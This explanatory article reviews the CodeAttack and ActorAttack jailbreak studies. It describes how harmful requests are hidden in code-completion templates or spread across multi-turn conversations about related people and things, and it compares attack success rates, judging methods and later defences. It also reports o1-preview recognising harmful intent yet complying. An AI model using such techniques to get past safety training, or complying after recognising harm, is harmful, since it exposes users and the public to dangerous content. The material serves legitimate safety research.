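# CodeAttack and ActorAttack: two Shanghai AI Lab studies of how safety training fails to generalize

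## Safety training and the inputs it does not cover

Safety training is the fine-tuning that companies use to make the large language models they release refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. CodeAttack and ActorAttack are two jailbreak methods that researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities developed in 2024 to test where safety training fails. CodeAttack turns a harmful request into a piece of code for the model to complete. ActorAttack spreads the request over a conversation about people and things connected with the harmful subject. The researchers give much the same explanation for why both methods work, which is that the models can handle kinds of input that their safety training did not cover.

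Qibing Ren of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the first author of both papers, and Jing Shao, Junchi Yan and Lizhuang Ma worked on both. *Exploring Safety Generalization Challenges of Large Language Models via Code* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAttack. Its co-authors included researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and East China Normal University. The paper was published in August 2024 as *CodeAttack* (2024) in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a companion to the ACL's main conference. *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack that October, and its ten authors included researchers at Beihang University. The ACL's main conference published that paper in July 2025 as *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2025). The new version renames the method ActorBreaker and links it to "natural distribution shifts",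 its term for ordinary-looking prompts that are related in meaning to a harmful request but missing from safety training. The public code still uses the name ActorAttack. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, which newer systems have since replaced.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. Its developers have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) throughout a vast body of text, and adjust it according to how wrong each prediction was. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use almost anything they can collect. The model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar, chemistry, Python and Portuguese. It also picks up biases and toxic material from the text, much of which comes from the internet.

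Models learn to refuse later in training, and from much less data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that paid workers have written to sample prompts. People then compare several of the model's outputs and say which they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. They judge harmlessness as well as helpfulness and honesty, so the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. At Anthropic, some workers picked the more helpful of an assistant's replies, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and ranked those.

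Such examples cost far more to make than raw text does to collect, and they tend to look alike. The CodeAttack paper points out that safety training deals mainly with ordinary language, in both requests and answers. The ActorAttack paper adds that existing safety datasets consist mostly of single questions with single answers. A model that learns to refuse from these examples may not refuse a harmful request written as a program or split across five messages.

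### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). They proposed two failure modes of safety training, used them to design attacks, and tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The main test set was 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing, and they labelled the answers by hand.

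They use "competing objectives" to mean a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions or continue text and its training to refuse. In one of their attacks, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a fixed, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once a reply has begun with "Certainly, here is", the most likely continuation is what the user asked for, even if it is harmful, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the pretraining text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts under this attack. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%.

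Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, which encodes data as plain characters, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Large models learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but their safety data probably contained little or none of it. When the researchers encoded the harmful prompts and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, compared with 3% for the same prompts in plain English. For Claude v1.3, the rate rose from 0% to 38%.

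GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded prompts. Another 91% of its answers were unclear, which the researchers attributed to the model's inability to read the encoding. The weaker model gave fewer harmful answers to these prompts only because it could not understand them.

These results suggest a testable prediction. If mismatched generalization is the right diagnosis, a model should refuse less often as inputs differ more from its safety training data (a larger distribution shift), provided it still understands the request. Once it no longer does, its answers should become confused and the attack should fail. More capable models can understand requests that differ more from the safety data, which is why Wei and colleagues argue that building larger models will not solve the problem and may make it worse.

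Wei and colleagues had reason to think that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play. A popular role-play jailbreak that worked on 75% of the prompts with GPT-4 never worked on Claude, which refused even a harmless control question in the same framing. But for each of the 32 prompts, some other method worked on Claude. This is what one would expect if safety training is effective on the kinds of input it covers and not much beyond them.

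The evidence has two weaknesses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so they could only infer that an input lies far from the safety examples. The Base64 result also depends on more than the unusual form of the request. Encoding the request alone raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4 only to 9%, or three prompts out of 32. The larger effect required an encoded answer as well, which Wei and colleagues take to mean that the first words of a reply influence whether the model refuses. The agreeable opening exploits this too. A successful attack does not by itself show which failure caused it. The same difficulty arises with code, which is an unusual form for a request but also something models have been trained extensively to complete.

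Later work has refined the distinction without fully settling it. Peláez-González and colleagues define it by regions of the training data. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful answers overlap, and mismatched generalization covers the pretraining material that the preference data leaves out. They add a region they call lack of robustness, where the preference data includes harmful requests but too few for the refusals to hold up under pressure, and a mixed category for attacks that exploit more than one weakness. This scheme separates having no examples from having too few, but a researcher who sees only that the model answered can't tell which was the cause.

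*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) measures how well safety carries over between tasks and prompting styles, which earlier benchmarks, with their standardized inputs, had overlooked. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) interpret their results in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* as support for mismatched generalization, though they tested only one model on 70 prompts.

### How researchers count a jailbreak

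Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the model's answer as harmful. This rate depends considerably on how a study is set up, including which requests it uses.

In the CodeAttack study, Ren and colleagues used AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) had made for their own experiments in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its harmful behaviours are short instructions on themes such as misinformation and cybercrime. Zou and colleagues report 500 of them, while Ren and colleagues count 520. The list has some repetition, and for their finer experiments Ren and colleagues switched to a subset of 50 that other researchers had picked to minimize duplicates.

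The ActorAttack study drew on HarmBench, a later and broader collection. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, had found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, so that nobody could say which attack was strongest. They wrote 510 harmful behaviours, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. Of these, 400 consist of text and the other 110 come with an image. They also wrote the success rate down as a formula. For a harmful behaviour *y* and *N* test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

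ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to a prompt and *c* is the judge's verdict, 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Even the permitted length of the answer matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could move the rate by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier papers, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so *c* is usually a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers for harmfulness. Many of the automatic judges that Mazeika and colleagues examined made mistakes on simple cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies, or harmful text on an unrelated subject. HarmBench includes its own judge, whose judgments match people's about as well as GPT-4's do, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies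 for Assurance and Security* (2026).

Both Shanghai studies relied on OpenAI models as judges. For CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4 and found 95% agreement with a majority vote of human raters. For ActorAttack, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. That is a stricter standard than the original AdvBench one, under which any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction was enough. They also compared GPT-4o with two other automatic judges, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and OpenAI's moderation tool, and with the majority verdict of ten people. The attack success rates came out as follows:

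| Judge | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 80% | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 100% | 94% | 96% |

The measured success rate of the same attack on Llama-3-8B is 58% or 100%, depending on which program judges the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rate is within six percentage points of the human-judged rate in all three columns. This suggests that GPT-4o is a reliable judge but doesn't prove it, because two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers.

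The number of tries per request can distort a comparison just as badly. Suppose a hypothetical method succeeds 40% of the time on a single try. If each request gets three independent tries and counts as a success when any of them works, all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the success rate rises to 78% even though the method is no better. In general, *k* independent tries with success probability *p* give a success rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 32 tries, a method that works one time in twenty reaches 81%.

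In the CodeAttack paper's main comparison, CodeAttack had one try per request, while three rival methods had three and another had 32, which if anything put CodeAttack at a disadvantage. ActorAttack normally gets three different conversations per request and needs only one to succeed, so its headline success rate is not directly comparable with CodeAttack's. Wei and colleagues used an even looser standard for what they called an adaptive attack, which succeeds if any of 28 methods does. On Claude v1.3, their best single method worked on 84% of the prompts and the adaptive attack worked on all of them.

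In practice tries are seldom independent, because a request that fails once is likely to fail again. If a method always worked on the same 40% of requests and never on the rest, three tries would still yield 40%. The ActorAttack results fall between that case and full independence. Ren and colleagues sorted the people and things in their conversations into six types. Against GPT-4o, conversations built on one type succeeded for 44% of requests, two types together for 58% and all six for 80%. Six independent tries at 44% each would have reached 97%. Ren and colleagues took the rise as evidence that each type exposes different weaknesses in a model, but extra tries would produce some rise even if the types were interchangeable. A later reanalysis, *SoK* (2026), found that the gain levels off and concluded that additional paths mainly raise the chance of finding one that works.

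## CodeAttack: harmful requests rewritten as code completion

For CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues wrote an unfinished program, inserted each harmful request into it and had the model complete the code, so that the finished program contained the answer. They did not search for a wording that worked. They chose code because models train on large amounts of it and because it looks very different from ordinary language. Earlier researchers had disguised requests with ciphers, but Ren and colleagues suspected that ciphered text is more familiar to a model than it looks to a person, since it carries the same meaning. One such attack, CipherChat, worked on an average of only 9% of requests across the eight models they tested.

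### The three parts of the prompt

The first part of the program stores the request in a string, a queue or a stack. For a harmless request such as "Write a recipe for bread", the string holds the sentence intact. The queue holds the five words separately and returns them in the order they went in. The stack returns the most recent item first, so the words go in backwards, from "bread" to "Write", and come out in the right order. Ren and colleagues varied the data structure to change how closely the stored request resembles ordinary language, and ranked the string as the closest and the stack as the most distant.

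The second part is a function that recovers the request. The model has to write the missing code, which differs by data structure. This part varies how much the prompt looks like a real program. A prompt could instead describe the same step in comments, the plain-English notes programmers leave in code.

The third part is an empty list for the steps of the task. For bread, the model might fill it with mixing the dough, letting it rise and baking it. The model's answer is therefore the contents of a variable, and Ren and colleagues reasoned that safety training data would rarely include such a task. Here too, the prompt can instead use a comment to request the steps. The rest of the program is the same for every request.

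### Results on eight models

The main test used all of AdvBench and eight models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released in 2023 and early 2024. Ren and colleagues set the models to give their most likely output, and extracted the text from the completed list before passing it to the GPT-4 judge. These are the attack success rates ("Claude-1" is the paper's label for Claude Instant):

| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
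|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of more than 80% on all the models, and Ren and colleagues repeat the figure on the project's website. The figure comes from taking the best encoding for each model, which gives rates from 80% to 94%. No single version of the attack exceeded 80% on every model. With stacks, the best encoding on average, the attack worked on 70% of requests for Llama-2-70b and 54% for Llama-2-7b. These are still high rates for a fixed prompt. None of the rival methods in the comparison exceeded 4% on the two Claude models.

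Ren and colleagues interpret the rising averages as evidence that safety training generalizes less well as the input becomes less like ordinary language. Of the eight models, only Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4 follow that pattern. They account for the whole increase from queues to stacks, since the rate of harmful answers fell for each of the other five. Most of the earlier increase, from strings to queues, comes from the two Llama-2 models. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 gave harmful answers to about nine in ten requests even when the request appeared in the program as a plain sentence, and became slightly less likely to do so as the encoding became less like ordinary language.

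The weaker models look safer with stacks because they often fail to recover the request. Ren and colleagues found that these models tended to mistake its first word for the whole task. Given the bread request, such a model would try to follow the instruction "Write". The attack then fails without the model refusing. In Wei and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's low success rate on Base64 had the same cause. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from a refusal.

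CodeLlama-70b is a version of Llama-2-70b that Meta trained further on code. When CodeAttack stored the request in a string, it succeeded on 93% of requests for CodeLlama and 40% for Llama-2-70b, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that specializing a model in code can make it less safe in that domain. The gap was only 3 points with queues (93% against 90%) and 12 points with stacks. Better decoding can't explain this pattern, because the gap is widest with strings, which need no decoding. CodeLlama may have a stronger tendency to complete code, or its refusals may be weaker in general. The comparison doesn't include how often the two models refuse the same requests in plain English, which would help distinguish these explanations.

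### Changing one part at a time

Ren and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, on four of the models using the 50-request subset of AdvBench, so each request accounts for two percentage points. The first row below is the standard Python prompt with the request in a string, and each later row changes one thing about it.

| Version of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 |
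|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 12% | 92% | 24% |
| Comments describe how to recover the request | 94% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Comments ask for the answer | 82% | 6% | 42% | 10% |
| C++ in place of Python | 90% | 16% | 92% | 72% |
| Go in place of Python | 92% | 40% | 96% | 74% |

Replacing code with comments weakened the attack on every model except GPT-3.5, where the effect was small and varied in direction. The failures also differed from those with stacks. When comments described how to recover the request, Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-2 often substituted a harmless task. For example, one request for a fake news article that could cause panic produced a list of healthy eating habits. The models had evidently detected a problem with the request, so safety training still had some effect. Results with queues were less consistent. Using a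 function instead of comments raised the attack's success rate from 4% to 32% on GPT-4-1106 but only from 34% to 36% on Claude-2.

Claude-2's rate rose from 24% with the Python prompt to 74% with the Go prompt. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Go's small share of the code that models train on. Claude-2's 72% rate with C++ doesn't fit this explanation well, since they count C++ among the popular languages. GPT-4-1106 fits it better, with 12% for Python, 16% for C++ and 40% for Go. GPT-4 translated the Python prompt into the other languages, and its Go program is organized differently from the original, so more than the language changed.

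In the last of these experiments, Ren and colleagues placed a harmless sorting program, quicksort, ahead of the attack prompt. With the request in a queue, the success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. Placing the same program ahead of plain-English requests had no effect, and neither model gave a harmful answer to any of them. Code in the prompt therefore helps the attack only if the request is part of the program. The increases amount to five requests on GPT-4-1106, few enough to be chance, and nine on Claude-2.

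### Distance from ordinary language or a habit of completing code?

Ren and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is mismatched generalization, in which the prompt is too different from the safety training data for the model to refuse. The second is that models learn from code training to prioritize completing a program over avoiding harm, which sounds much more like competing objectives.

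The distance explanation needs a measure of distance, and the paper has none. Its authors rank the three encodings "intuitively". A rerun by Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, a study of a different code-based jailbreak, casts doubt on the ranking. They tried all three encodings on 12 newer models, with requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was specific enough to act on. The overall averages were 36% for strings, 40% for queues and 56% for stacks, the same order as before but at lower rates. Splitting the models by type gives a different picture:

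| Encoding | Five models reached through company servers | Seven smaller models run locally |
|---|---|---|
| String | 30% | 40% |
| Queue | 29% | 47% |
| Stack | 76% | 41% |

On the company-hosted models, which include GPT-4.1 Mini and Kimi-K2, breaking the request into separate words made no difference, but reversing their order more than doubled the success rate. GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed nearly the same pattern in the original test, with small gains from queues and large ones from stacks. A simpler reading is that these models recognize a harmful request when its words appear in order, even inside code, and often miss it when they have to reassemble it. On this reading, safety training still fails to carry over to input the models can understand, but the success rate needn't rise steadily as the input gets further from ordinary language.

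Stacks did not raise the average attack success rate on the smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 34% with queues to 12% with stacks, similar to the earlier drop on Llama-2-7b. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it stayed at 8% or 9% with every encoding. Confusion probably doesn't explain that low rate, since it was just as low with strings, which need no decoding.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, an attack-testing framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, did measure something close to distance. They calculated the perplexity of attack prompts, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a prompt of *n* tokens it is

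PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ⱼ | *t*₁ … *t*ⱼ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. CodeAttack prompts scored 5.43, which means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely ones. The score for PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, was 23.63. For FlipAttack, which scrambles characters, it was 412.

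Wang and colleagues conclude that CodeAttack prompts closely resemble natural language. A safer conclusion is that the prompts are predictable, as tidy and repetitive code usually is. A low score suggests that they are close to what models saw in pretraining, but it can't show that they are far from the safety data.

The second explanation is just as hard to isolate. Nearly every change that makes the prompt more like code also makes it less like ordinary language, so both explanations predict a stronger attack. Ren and colleagues added the sorting program to test the habit of completing code, but it also changes both things at once. Comparing programming languages separates the explanations better. If a habit learned from code training drove the attack, it should be strongest in the languages models have practised most, so Python should work better than Go. Go did at least slightly better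 on all four models. This favours distance from ordinary language as the explanation, though it fits poorly with the paper's account that the sorting program helps by bringing the prompt closer to the training data.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, propose a third explanation. In safety training data, refusals almost always come in the first few words of an answer, so a model learns to refuse there or not at all. They counted refusals by two Llama-3 models across 800 attack prompts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct began a refusal within the first five tokens 441 times and only twice after that. CodeAttack exploits this well because the harmful request may become clear only after the model has completed some of the code, when it is already past the point where it learned to refuse.

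To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained models to refuse at any point in an answer. Some training examples showed the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. A second training objective rewarded the model for switching to "sorry" after every token of a harmful answer. Together, the two methods cut CodeAttack's success rate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 80.5% to 5.5%. When they trained the base version of Llama-3-70B, the success rate was 86% with ordinary safety training, 88% after adding only the partial harmful answers, and 28% after adding only the second objective.

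The training requests came from BeaverTails, a general safety dataset, and Yuan and colleagues consider CodeAttack outside what this training covered. A model can apparently learn to refuse harmful code without safety examples in code, which weakens the case that distance alone explains the attack. But part of the gain may come from refusing too much. The trained base model refused 64% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 18.8%. Adding 200 borderline examples lowered this to 18%, while the average success rate of six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. Yuan and colleagues don't report CodeAttack's rate separately for that version, so the size of the effect without over-refusal is uncertain.

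### Tests on newer models

The original results on older OpenAI models held up when other researchers tested the attack. Yuan and colleagues graded answers to 200 harmful questions by hand and found success rates of 82.5% on GPT-4 and 85% on ChatGPT. In the ActorAttack paper, Ren and colleagues ran the stack version against newer models on HarmBench. It succeeded on 70.5% of requests to GPT-4o, 66% to Llama-3-70B, 46% to Llama-3-8B and 39.5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 2% on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The average over six models was 48.5%, compared with 78% for the stack version in the first study, but the two studies used different requests as well as different models.

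Reasoning before answering does not by itself explain the result on o1-preview, because CodeAttack's success rate varies widely among reasoning models. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports results for six of them, using a subset of AdvBench and a looser standard that counted a harmfulness score of 3 out of 5 as a success. The rate was 2% on GPT-5 and 24% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 54% on o1-mini, 56% on o3-mini, 94% on Qwen3-235B and 96% on DeepSeek-R1.

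The widest comparison is in *OpenRT*, for which Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on HarmBench and counted only a score of 5 as a success. CodeAttack's average rate was 59%, and it exceeded 70% on 11 of the models. The differences between developers are large:

| Model | CodeAttack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% |
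| Qwen3-Max | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.5% |

These rates are a weak guide to a model's overall safety. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest rate, 8.5%, yet a set of older jailbreak templates worked on it 98.5% of the time. Conversely, eleven of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, while CodeAttack, by then almost two years old, succeeded on more than a quarter of requests. The model's safety training seems to cover many familiar attacks better than it covers code.

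Results for the same model can also differ widely between studies. CodeAttack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 24% in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, 51% in *OpenRT*, and either 28% or 68% in *BreakFun*, depending on whether the request was in a string or a stack. The studies used different requests and judges, but the encoding can also matter a lot, since *BreakFun* used the same requests and judge for both of its results.

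The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025. For later models, there is broader evidence on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests, as CodeAttack's fixed template did on the early models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) reports none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in either random or expert-guided searches. The same tests found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

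## ActorAttack: harmful goals approached through ordinary questions

Unlike CodeAttack, which disguises the form of a harmful request, ActorAttack approaches the subject indirectly through a series of questions in plain English. Each question moves closer to the harmful content the attacker wants.

### People and things connected with a goal

Ren and colleagues took the idea from actor-network theory, a sociological approach that Bruno Latour set out in his 1987 book *Science in Action*. In this theory, an actor is anything that makes a difference within a network of relationships, so a textbook or a government agency can be an actor as well as a scientist. Ren and colleagues looked for the actors around a harmful goal and sorted them into six types by role, which include carrying out the activity, facilitating it, spreading it and regulating it. Each type can include people as well as things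 such as books, media and social movements.

The result is a tree with two layers. The goal is the root, the six types form the first layer, and named actors form the second. For the harmless goal of baking bread, four of the six branches might look like this:

| Role | A person | Something other than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Lionel Poilâne, a Paris baker | A village's communal oven |
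| Facilitation | Louis Pasteur, who studied yeast | Packaged dried yeast |
| Distribution | Julia Child, who taught cooking on television | The book *English Bread and Yeast Cookery* |
| Regulation | A food inspector | France's 1993 decree on traditional bread |

A conversation can start from any actor in the tree. Latour's theory contributes only this way of sorting the actors, and the attack's success is not evidence for or against it.

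ActorAttack works in two stages. First, an attacker model (the language model that runs the attack) fills in the tree from its general knowledge and picks an actor. It then plans a path from that actor to the goal and writes a question for each step. With Julia Child as the actor, the conversation might go from her career to her television programmes and then to how she made French bread. The attacker model writes all the questions before it contacts the target model, so it has to guess the target's answers. Ren and colleagues expected these guesses to be good enough because language models learn from similar data and so tend to give similar answers.

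The full version also adapts to the target. The attacker model picks another actor if the target has no information about the chosen one, and it revises any question the target refuses. A conversation has at most five questions, and the attack normally uses three actors for each harmful request.

### Results on HarmBench

The 2025 paper reports an average success rate of 77.7% over six models from 2023 and 2024. On five of them, excluding o1-preview, the average was 81.2% with adaptation and 72.7% with the questions fixed in advance. The 2024 version of the paper gives these rates for the five:

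| Model | With adaptation | Questions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Average | 78.8% | 70.5% |

In the 2025 version, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with adaptation rises to 78.5%. This accounts for the whole increase in the five-model average, from 78.8% to 81.2%. It also moves Claude from clearly the most resistant of the five models to level with GPT-3.5.

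Most of the attack's success doesn't depend on adapting the questions to the target's replies. Questions that the attacker model wrote without seeing any replies worked on most requests for every model in the table. This fits Ren and colleagues' guess that different models give similar answers, and suggests that the models share many weaknesses.

On o1-preview, ActorAttack succeeded for 60% of requests, compared with 2% for CodeAttack. The model's reasoning sometimes identified the harmful intent and noted that it should follow the safety policy, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's goals of being helpful and being safe may conflict, which is an explanation based on competing objectives. Mismatched generalization fits these cases less well, since the model had recognized the harm and connected it with the policy.

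Ren and colleagues also compared ActorAttack with Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn attack by Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan. Crescendo also starts with a harmless question and escalates, but it relies on a fixed set of handwritten examples. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes its conversations repetitive and less effective for requests that differ from the examples. Crescendo's average success rate is 49.3% in the 2025 paper's results table but 45.0% in its text.

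To measure variety, they ran each attack three times and converted every question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the *n* questions that came at the same point in different conversations about the same goal:

Diversity = 1 − (2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ).

The sum covers every pair of vectors. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, so identical questions score 0. ActorAttack's questions were more varied than Crescendo's on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the attack succeeded more often at every query budget tested. The measure captures differences in the questions' meaning, so two conversations about different actors could score as diverse and still exploit the same weakness in the target.

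### Natural distribution shift

The 2024 version presented ActorAttack mainly as a way to hide harmful intent across several messages. The 2025 version, which won Ren and colleagues an Outstanding Paper award at the ACL conference, presents it as a case of natural distribution shift. The attack still relies on inputs that safety training missed, but these inputs look ordinary. A developer could filter for Base64 text or half-finished programs, or add examples of them to the safety data, because they stand out. A question about a historical figure is harder to single out because it looks like millions of others.

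Ren and colleagues checked this with Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, two classifiers that estimate how likely a prompt is to be unsafe. Both rated ActorAttack's questions as much less likely to be unsafe than the original requests. Llama Guard 2 also scored them lower than Crescendo's questions. But Llama Guard 2 missed many harmful answers when Ren and colleagues tried it as a judge, so its low scores don't prove that a more careful reader would find the questions innocent.

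ActorAttack changes what the user asks about and also spreads the request over several messages. Other studies suggest that either change alone can be enough to get past safety training. Addepalli (2025), in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, describes single questions that language models wrote to fit a harmful answer. GPT-4o refused all the original requests but complied with more than 90% of the reworded ones. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) changed the structure of requests while keeping their meaning constant, for example by going from one message to several, and found that safety outcomes differed.

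Together these results make it plausible that safety training is tied to the way harmful requests are usually phrased and laid out.

### Which message should the model refuse?

If each question is ordinary, it is unclear which one the model should have refused. Refusing the first would mean refusing everyone who is curious about the same person or book. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, assumes that any one message may read as "benign, ambiguous, or incomplete". It also argues against waiting for clear evidence, because once a model has produced harmful text, someone may already have copied it, and a model that can use tools may have taken an irreversible action.

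When Ren and colleagues built training data from their attack, they used a judge model to find the first harmful reply in each conversation and put the refusal there. This rule defines where the model should refuse, but it does so by the reply rather than the question. To follow it, a model has to anticipate that its next answer would be harmful, even though the question looks harmless.

Later studies consider the whole conversation. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a model declines at the fourth message because of the direction of all four, and explains that the last message alone would not have revealed the intent. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a retrained reasoning model refused when a conversation began to turn towards harm. The share of harmful responses under a version of Crescendo fell from 52.5% before retraining to 15%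 after. So a model can learn to find a reasonable point to refuse, at least against Crescendo. ActorAttack may be harder to stop, because Llama Guard 2 rated its questions as less harmful than Crescendo's.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that models' internal representation of harmfulness shifts during a conversation, often away from the one that single prompts produce. It also becomes more consistent and easier to separate from harmless content as the conversation goes on. A detector built from single prompts could therefore miss a signal that is present. Attack success was associated with changes in a partly separate representation related to refusal, which fits the cases in which o1-preview recognized the harm and answered anyway.

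Safety training lacks examples in which the right response to an ordinary question depends on the messages before it. Adding ActorAttack's questions one by one, each paired with a refusal, would not supply such examples and would teach a model to refuse harmless questions.

### How well the success rates hold up

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study of defenses from the same laboratory and several of the same authors, measured a success rate of 58.5% for ActorAttack on Llama-3-8B, compared with 79% in the ActorAttack paper. It used ready-made questions from the dataset released with ActorAttack, and HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. ActorAttack's original rate without adaptation was 68%, so using fixed questions could explain about half of the gap. The change of judge may explain much of the rest, because automatic judges had disagreed widely about this model's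 answers.

Lu and colleagues also report how often each model complied with HarmBench requests when nobody used an attack, which puts the success rates in perspective:

| Model | Plain requests | ActorAttack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.7% | 58.5% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.8% | 71.5% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.3% | 76% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 70% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.4% | 83.5% | – |
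| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 79% | – |

ActorAttack raised the rate by 47 percentage points on Llama-3-8B but by only 13 on Mistral-7B, which already complied with most plain requests. The two DeepSeek models, small reasoning models from 2025, have the highest ActorAttack rates in the table, and they also had little safety training to bypass.

The Crescendo column is a less reliable comparison. Lu and colleagues ran Crescendo with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker model and GPT-4o as the judge. On Mistral-7B it did worse than asking directly, which reflects the set-up more than Crescendo itself.

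Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks under common conditions. They used 159 HarmBench requests, the same attacker model (Qwen-2.5-32B) throughout, and GPT-4o with three different sets of judging instructions. In the generous setting, ActorAttack had five actors and up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, it had one actor and no restarts, and every attack had at most ten exchanges. The last two columns count an answer as a success only if all three judges agreed:

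| Target | ActorAttack, five actors | ActorAttack, one actor | ActorAttack, one actor, judges agree | Crescendo, limited setting, judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 25.2% | 18.9% | 45.9% |

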